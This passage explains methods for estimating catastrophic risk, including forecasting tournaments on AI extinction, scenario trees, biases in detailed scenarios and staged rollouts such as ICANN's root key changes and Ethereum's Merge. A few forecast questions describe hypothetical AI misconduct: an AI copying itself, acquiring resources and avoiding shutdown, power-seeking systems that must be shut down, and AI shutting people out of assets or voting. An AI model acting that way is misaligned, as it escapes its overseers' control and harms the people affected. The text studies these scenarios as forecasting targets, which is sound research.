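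With 5 °C of warming and all sources of sea-level rise included, the experts' 83rd percentile for 2100 was 174 cm. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later gave 161 cm at the same percentile for a high-emissions scenario that includes poorly understood ice processes. The agreement offers little independent support, because the panel based that projection partly on the same elicitation.

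### Whom to trust about events that have never happened

The sea-level study could use seed questions about ice, but relevant seed questions are much harder to find for human extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

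By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

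The institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried forecasters. This is only weak evidence that near-term skill is irrelevant, because the main groups were too similar in accuracy to distinguish them. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events or slow trends, on which a forecaster could do well by expecting little to happen.

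A different choice of seed questions could have produced a clear winner. Experts did better on AI, giving an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, compared with 9.7 per cent from superforecasters. For example, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. But superforecasters came closer on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50.

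Treating each group as a single forecaster and multiplying its probabilities for the four AI results makes those results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the other group's. Weighting the groups by that ratio would put the chance of extinction from AI at almost 3 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent under equal weights. But all four results depended on how fast AI was improving. If they count as only one observation, the ratio is about 2.8 and the pooled estimate is 2.3 per cent. A forecaster can also be right about the speed of AI progress but wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

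More recent AI forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the most famous, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important ones.

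Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. His review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7, though it underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to trust them less about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to accept company leaders' views on safety. Leaders could be right about what their products will do and still have a financial reason to play down the danger.

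A good record is more useful when the new questions resemble the old ones. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored 0.26 points per question below a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12.08 points below. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on less ordinary questions.

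Organisers could look for seed questions about the next few years that divide people who disagree about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 participants. Those worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. If the worried group gives such an event a 30 per cent chance and the sceptics give it 10 per cent, its occurrence should triple the odds that the worried group is right. Closing a gap of more than a hundredfold would take several independent events of this kind.

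### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some safety reports give probabilities so small that no expert's record could test them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives only the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

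In one example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance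 of a flaw somewhere.

The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that its conclusion may still be correct.

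The number easiest to dispute is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. If it is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, a possible flaw adds almost nothing to the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who relies on such a low figure should have to justify it. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They do not think the same reasoning forbids everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, which could not plausibly destroy the world and is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one.

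*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped write a safety analysis of the Geneva collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If such an analysis had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk would already be 10⁻¹², so a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ can be the result of a calculation but not a reasonable estimate of the danger.

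Ord and colleagues' formula is a weighted average of probabilities. In the one-in-a-billion example, the report's estimate gets a weight of 0.999 and the estimate of someone with no sound argument gets 0.001. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would give 1.01 in a billion, so the possibility that the report's argument is flawed would barely change the result.

A committee can reduce the risk by asking for a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But if both rely on a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong theory would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the risk is at least one in ten million, however many more arguments the committee collects from people who accept that theory.

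## Scenario elicitation

In scenario elicitation, experts describe how they expect harm to come about and what to watch for. A committee would not learn this from an overall estimate alone, such as an 8 per cent chance of harm. It can calculate the overall probability from the probabilities of the scenarios.

### From paths to a number

The experts name the paths that lead from the decision to harm, and those that avoid it. They give each step a probability conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a path, and adding up the paths that end in harm gives the total:

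P(harm) = Σ P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a warning sign may appear around a network upgrade, such as operators' computers falling behind. The experts give the sign a probability of 0.2. They think harm will follow with probability 0.3 if it appears and 0.025 if it does not. The total is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

As in the earlier examples, a sound upgrade gains 10 and a harmful one loses 60. Going ahead whether or not the sign appears is worth 9.2 − 4.8 = 4.4. If the committee can wait to see whether the sign appears, it should drop the upgrade if the sign does appear, because going ahead would then be worth 7 − 18 = −11. Without the sign, going ahead is worth 8.25. The chance of no sign is 0.8, so this plan is worth 0.8 × 8.25 = 6.6, which is 2.2 more than going ahead regardless.

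The committee gets those 2.2 units only if the sign can appear before the commitment point. If operators' computers don't fall behind until the upgrade is live and users have moved their money, the committee will already have gone ahead, and the plan is worth 4.4. If the sign has a one in four chance of appearing in time, the gain is 0.55. The total risk is 8 per cent in every case, so the experts should give each step a date as well as a probability.

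### Finding the signs that matter most

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find informative signs. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it on the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of that outcome. Then they thought of events that were at least 10 per cent likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and that would raise their estimate a lot. They picked the best one, described it in more detail, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. Most repeated this for two later dates.

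A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One expert worried that AI systems would take away many people's control over their own lives. The writers counted this as having happened if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1 per cent of the population for a year, stop at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election, or cross one of several similar thresholds.

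Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question to narrow the list, then about 20 minutes on each of those that remained. Eleven experts who were worried about AI answered a few each. To measure how informative a question is, McCaslin and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when an outcome is certain and highest when its probability is one half:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

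If U is the final outcome and c is the event in the question, the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer should remove is

1 − [P(c) H(P(U | c)) + P(not c) H(P(U | not c))] / H(P(U))

In the upgrade example, learning whether the sign has appeared reduces the committee's uncertainty about harm from 0.279 to an average of 0.216, a drop of about 23 per cent. The formula does not include the sign's date, so a sign that can appear only after the commitment point scores just as well.

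| Event and date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of assets, voting or movement, 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers have to shut down a costly, power-seeking AI, 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| High investment in AI, with weak signs of safety, 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No general AI that experts consider aligned with human aims, 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
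| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.3% | not asked |

The superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and found nine of them more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The popular questions were a weak comparison, since users of forecasting sites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The averages are also sensitive to individual answers. One superforecaster gave the 2030 event in the table a 0.5 per cent chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. For that person, learning whether the event happened would remove 25 per cent of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with an average of about 0.5 per cent for the other seven.

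The dates are a bigger problem for decision-makers. The experts' questions about 2050 to 2070 removed 5.9 per cent of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for questions about 2030. A developer deciding this year whether to publish a model's weights can't use an answer that won't be known until 2070.

### Two camps look for a test

Signs expected by 2030 could still be useful if they showed which experts to believe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results of the 22-participant project mentioned in the previous section. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, and the 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the typical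 sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which the two summarised each other's views.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
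| AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

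One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

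Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Another part is that sceptics were looking for real-world evidence of AI doing harm or seeking power, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. But the table suggests that much of the dispute is about timing, since the two groups nearly agree over a 1,000-year horizon.

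Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely end with one side adopting the other's view either. In a survey of researchers who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### How detail distorts the estimate

A more detailed story often seems more likely, although adding a detail can never raise its probability. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman showed it with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14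 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

People also tend to judge an event more probable when it is split into parts, or unpacked. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American's death was due to natural causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58 per cent. Others judged the parts, and gave heart disease 22 per cent, cancer 18 and other natural causes 33, a total of 73. Expertise offers limited protection against this effect. Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) had doctors read one patient's case and each judge one of four outcomes, only one of which could happen. The doctors' average probabilities added up to 164 per cent. Tetlock, who studied political experts for two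 decades, found that working through detailed scenarios most inflated the estimates of open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast best.

McCaslin and colleagues may have seen the same thing happen. They asked seven of their superforecasters to estimate the risk of extinction in 16 scenarios, one for every combination of four events. The group's average risk was 0.94 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in the survey several months before. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, and the other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself might be responsible, but can't tell which.

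Tree diagrams can also make a danger look too small, because people tend to forget the causes that a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When about half of the causes were removed, the share of failures attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from 8 to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Small errors in the probability of each step also compound over a long chain. Six steps with a probability of 0.6 each give a combined probability of 4.7 per cent, while six steps at 0.7 give 11.8 per cent.

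The opponents in Rosenberg and colleagues' project disagreed about whether extinction or survival required the longer chain of events. Sceptics argued that extinction required many unlikely steps in a row. One of the worried participants replied that survival seemed to require the long chain, since many things would all have to go right. Whoever draws the scenario tree can therefore influence the result before anyone estimates a probability.

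### Correcting the number

Organisers can ask an expert for the total risk first, then for the steps that lead to it, and then ask the expert to reconcile the two. The survey McCaslin and colleagues used did part of this automatically. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk at 0.1 per cent, gives an event a 5 per cent chance, and says the risk would be 10 per cent if the event happened. That path alone contributes 0.5 per cent, so at least one answer must be wrong. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey prompted them to revise.

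Analysts can have experts unpack success as thoroughly as failure, then rescale the answers to add up to 100 per cent. In Tversky and Koehler's study, students' estimates for separate causes of death totalled 73 per cent for natural causes and 53 per cent for unnatural ones. Rescaling lowers the natural total to 58 per cent, which makes the figures consistent but not correct, since more than 90 per cent of deaths in the United States are from natural causes. Analysts can also have one group estimate the total and a second group build the scenario tree. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the detail has changed the result.

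The wording of a question can also reduce the conjunction error. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about heart attacks in men, 65 per cent of people made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many men out of 100. It is harder to picture 100 cases of a decision that people will make only once.

When several experts have built trees, organisers should average the trees' totals, not their branches. Suppose one expert thinks a sign is 50 per cent likely and would mean a 1 per cent risk, and another thinks it is 1 per cent likely and would mean a 50 per cent risk. Each puts the risk on that path at 0.5 per cent. Averaging the branches first gives 25.5 per cent for each step, which multiply to 6.5 per cent, 13 times what either expert believes. Averaging in this order may explain part of the 0.94 per cent, because McCaslin and colleagues averaged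 the scenarios' probabilities separately from the risks within them. The two forecasters' revisions could have raised the average to only about 0.8 per cent.

### Scoring the early steps

Organisers can score the first steps of a long tree even when its end will come too late to score. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend clusters of short-term questions that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to one another. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes using such clusters to tell early which of several planned-for futures is developing.

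In the upgrade example, the experts have committed in advance to lowering their estimate from 8 to 2.5 per cent if the deadline passes without the sign. Anyone who still says 8 should explain why to the committee. But the score tests only the 0.2 probability they gave to the sign appearing. It can't show whether harm would have followed the sign 30 per cent of the time.

The clearest recent trial of early scoring is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time up to the arrival of superhuman AI, then scrapped the draft and started over. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

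AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but the graders preferred the category average because seven of the 15 concern computing power. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be capable but unreliable. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was closer to zero to two months.

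This is a respectable result for so detailed a story, but the two endings follow from roughly the same early events, so the result doesn't show which ending is more likely. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned the way they can grade a test score. The group's expected dates moved later during 2025 and then, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), slightly earlier.

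A forecaster can identify the right mechanism but overestimate or underestimate its speed. Todd correctly argued in March 2025 that the main drivers of AI progress would keep working, but his forecasts were too low.

Early steps also need precise wording. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions for 2026. One cautious prediction was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was settled in July when several systems got perfect scores. Another was that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had by then resolved more than a dozen open questions, but people disagreed about whether the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper alone, so the prediction remained ambiguous.

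Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so early scores do not yet show which group is more accurate. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of McCaslin and colleagues' most informative questions to the public. This should make it possible to check the forecasts of a larger group, but the first answers are not due until 2030.

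### Doing without a single probability

Some methods use scenarios to improve a plan without estimating how likely each one is. One is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The exercise gives people a reason to voice doubts they would normally keep to themselves. The 2016 polio vaccine switch went ahead without a critical review of this kind.

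The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the reasons for it. The study counted and classified people's reasons but did not check whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they were too confident to begin with.

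A vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely, which distorts scenario probabilities. A premortem uses this effect deliberately to make people take failure seriously. A committee should therefore treat the result as a list of faults to test for, not as evidence that failure is likely. The list can also supply branches missing from the experts' tree.

Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan and looks for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert, Popper and Bankes described it at the RAND Corporation in 2003. Analysts and decision makers agree on the options, the uncertainties and what counts as failure. A computer model then runs each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The analysts search the results for the combination of conditions that best describes the failures, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again. The decision makers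 wait until the end to judge whether the remaining dangerous conditions are likely enough to matter.

Suppose a committee can't agree on p, the chance that an upgrade has a serious fault, or on d, the detection probability of a test that costs 1 and gives no false alarms. Testing first and going ahead after a clean result is worth

9 − 70p + 60pd

If d is 0.5, the plan loses on average only when p is above 22.5 per cent, and if d is 0.8, only when p is above 41 per cent. Members who put p at 2 and 15 per cent can therefore both support the plan if they agree that the test would catch at least half of the serious faults. They then argue about the quality of the test, which engineers can investigate, rather than the chance of a fault.

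Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) used robust decision making for the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen its terminals against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade. They worked out how likely extreme rise would have to be for the expense to pay off, and only then compared that probability with the scientific evidence. They found that early strengthening deserved serious consideration at one of the four facilities they studied. Most of the evidence for robust decision making comes from cases like this one, which show that the method can change a plan but not that the new plan turns out better. The method also depends on the model it uses, because a computer search can't find a failure that the model leaves out.

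Committees without a model can at least ask about the evidence on each side. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests that policymakers who hear an estimate of an AI risk also ask how strong the evidence is that it will occur and that it won't. Suppose the evidence supports harm to a degree of 0.05 and safety to a degree of 0.60. The remaining 0.35 is ignorance, so the chance of harm could be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent. An expert who had to give a single figure might say 8 per cent, and the committee would not learn how much of the uncertainty a trial could still resolve.

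## Staged rollouts of protocol upgrades

A staged rollout lets engineers observe some of a change's effects before everyone receives it. They watch a chosen measure at each stage and give the change to a larger group only if the measure stays within a set limit. Otherwise they hold the change where it is or roll it back. Software companies release updates this way, and AI developers use a version of it for new models. Engineers have to specify the measure, the limit and how long to watch beforehand, because people who have spent months preparing a launch can usually find a reason to accept an unclear result.

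### What a clean stage proves

Suppose a company gives an update to n users and nobody has a problem. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. With any higher failure rate, at least one failure would have shown up more than 95 per cent of the time. After 100 clean trials the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1 per cent. This is an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, not a best guess, and the true rate may well be far lower.

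The same formula shows how large a stage must be. For a fault that affects one user in 1,000:

| Users in the stage | Chance of seeing the fault | Users harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

A stage large enough to catch a rare fault 95 per cent of the time harms about three users on average, however rare the fault is. This is little harm if the fault only crashes a program, but staging is no use if a single failure could stop everyone's payments.

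The bound is also valid only if the trials are independent. If 600 users all connect through the same 20 servers, and the fault affects whole servers, the company has run only 20 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.5 per cent to about 14 per cent. Early users may also differ from later ones. People who volunteer for new releases probably maintain their machines better than people who never update them, so a clean result among volunteers is weak evidence about neglected machines.

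### Changing the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Servers called resolvers, which internet providers usually run, look up names for users. Since 2010, resolvers have been able to check digital signatures on the answers all the way up to the root, the top of the naming system. A signature from the root confirms the key of .com, and a signature from .com confirms the key of example.com. Every check therefore depends on one key, the root key signing key, which the resolver must already hold. A resolver that checks signatures but lacks the current key rejects the answers, and its users can't reach websites by name.

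ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the naming system, planned to replace this key for the first time in October 2017. The old key had no known weakness. According to ENOG's *KSK Roll Plan Discussion for October*, the main reason was to practise the replacement under normal conditions rather than after somebody had stolen the key. The slides also state that "no test environment can cover all possibilities".

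ICANN staged the steps of its rollover because it could not choose which users went first. Its *2017 KSK Rollover Operational Implementation Plan* (2016) divides the work into eight phases, from generating the new key to deleting the old one. In July 2017, ICANN published the new key alongside the old. Resolvers that update themselves would trust the new key after seeing it for 30 days. ICANN planned to start signing with the new key in October and revoke the old one a quarter later. The revocation was the commitment point, because ICANN could return to the old key until resolvers deleted it in response.

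The plan also called for ICANN to reverse any step that was still harming at least 0.5 per cent of internet users 72 hours later. Domain Incite worked out that this meant 19 to 20 million people. Matt Larson, ICANN's vice president of research, agreed that it was a big number and that a problem would have to be serious before ICANN considered reversing the change.

### Why ICANN waited a year

ICANN postponed the switch to the new key two weeks before it was due. A new feature allowed resolvers to report which keys they trusted, and about 12,000 addresses sent reports in September. Larson (2017) explained in *Root KSK roll delayed* that about 5 per cent of them had only the old key, and that the share on any given day was 6 to 8 per cent. ICANN had expected a few operators to miss the change because they had entered the old key by hand. Larson was more worried that others believed their systems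 had updated automatically when they had not.

Postponing was easy because the planners had allowed for it. In *Root KSK roll update*, Arends quotes a clause that let ICANN extend any phase if new information pointed to complications. Engineers at Verisign, which maintains the root's records, added in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that there was no urgent need for a new key. Delay therefore had few drawbacks and a fair chance of revealing something useful.

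But the reports were hard to interpret. Arends warned that nobody knew whether the reporting resolvers were typical, and a resolver may serve one person or a million. In early 2018 the share with only the old key rose, although operators had had months to update. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers found a major cause. Many of the addresses sent a single report and very few other queries, and those queries were often for names belonging to one VPN provider, whose app contained a copy of the old key. Each phone running the app could look like another unready resolver, and could appear again under a new address whenever it changed networks.

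The provider released corrected software, and by the middle of 2018 the share was back to around 8 per cent. That was about the level that had led ICANN to postpone the change, but researchers now estimated that few users depended on those resolvers. After a year's delay, ICANN decided to go ahead.

### October 2018 and after

ICANN switched keys all at once on 11 October 2018, but the change reached resolvers gradually because they store the root's list of keys for up to 48 hours. Müller and colleagues found that 7 per cent of resolvers had the newly signed list within an hour and more than half had it within 16 hours. One large European provider had refreshed its stored copy just before the switch, so it had almost two days to watch how the change affected others.

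Of the 35,719 resolvers that Müller and colleagues observed, 970 began rejecting valid answers after the switch, and 747 stopped checking signatures. Operators fixed most of the seriously affected resolvers within an hour. About 1 per cent of the measurement points relied entirely on a failing resolver, and more than 70 per cent of those had trouble for an hour or less. The best-known failure was an outage for customers of the Irish provider Eir, which Müller and colleagues trace to the key change.

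Four days after the switch, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) announced that no problem had come near the threshold for reversal. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018) mentions only two providers with outages that the change might have caused. However, APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) compared two sets of measurements and found that they pointed to very different outcomes, partly because neither counted users. ICANN could only estimate how close it was to the 0.5 per cent threshold, but the absence of complaints from millions of people was good evidence that it had not reached it.

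The largest surprise came later, in the requests that resolvers regularly send to the root servers for the current list of keys. At two of the 13 root servers, these requests rose from about 15 million a day before the switch to 75 million after it. When ICANN revoked the old key on 11 January 2019, they passed 200 million within a day. By March they exceeded a billion a day and made up 7 per cent of the two servers' traffic. Müller and colleagues suspect that bugs in older versions of BIND, a common resolver program, caused some machines with the wrong key to repeat the request over and over. The requests dropped sharply as soon as ICANN removed the old key from the list on 22 March.

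The root servers coped with the surge, but the planners had not foreseen it, and it began only after the commitment point. The fivefold rise in October had been a warning, but ICANN's rule for reversal was based on the number of users harmed, and the extra load on the servers harmed none. A second limit, on the number of requests, would have given ICANN a reason to investigate before it revoked the key.

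### The second change, in 2026

ICANN's next key change took much longer to prepare. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies where staff handle the key, and then new security hardware required a new key, which ICANN generated in 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists 11 January 2025 as the publication date and 11 October 2026 as the date of the switch. Resolvers therefore had 21 months to pick up the new key, compared with three in the original 2017 plan.

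In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers had adopted it. Nearly 5 per cent may therefore have been unready, about the same share that had led ICANN to stop the first change. But ICANN had seen in 2018 that the change could cause very little harm despite a figure like this, and this time it kept to the date.

*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, reports ICANN's announcement on 15 October that it had completed the switch to the new root zone key as planned. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing whether the new key was responsible. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a few isolated cases. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains,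 so email had piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key.

ICANN will revoke that key on 11 January 2027, and the same step set off the worst of the surge in 2019. ICANN has also proposed replacing the signature algorithm. *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) again allows staff to extend a phase or back out of it, but the public comments summarised in ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) include the complaint that it lacks defined criteria for adjusting the phases. Without such criteria, staff would have to decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it.

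### Rehearsals for a blockchain

A resolver can hold the old and new root keys at the same time, so different resolvers can switch on different days. The computers that run a blockchain have to switch together, because each recalculates the ledger and must get the same result as the others. If a tenth of them adopted new rules early, they would soon reject blocks that the rest accepted, and the ledger would split, as Bitcoin's would have under SegWit2x.

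Ethereum's developers therefore test upgrades in stages rather than releasing them to users in stages. They upgrade small private networks first, then public test networks, where the coins have no value. They also run shadow forks, in which a few computers copy the real ledger, switch to the new rules early and keep processing copies of real transactions. A shadow fork tests the software against the real ledger's size and traffic without putting anyone's money at risk. But like the replays for Glamsterdam, it can't show how people would behave under the new rules.

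The largest of these upgrades was the Merge, on 15 September 2022. Until then, miners had added blocks to Ethereum by using electricity to compete in a computing contest. The Merge gave the job to validators, who put up deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, and can lose them for cheating. Developers had started the validators' system as a separate chain in December 2020 and ran it for 21 months without user transactions. In 2022 they ran about a dozen shadow forks of the main network and put three public test networks through the Merge, one each in June, July and August. The Merge itself went through without halting the main network and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent.

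The rehearsals made this result more likely, but they were too few to provide strong statistical evidence. Even 15 independent rehearsals without a fault could not rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of up to 18 per cent. The committee in the earlier examples needs the chance of a fault to be below one in seven, which would take 20 such rehearsals to establish at the same confidence level. Ethereum's rehearsals had faults, and they were not independent because they used much of the same software. Most of the confidence in the upgrade had to come from understanding and fixing each fault, and from the validators' long record on their own chain.

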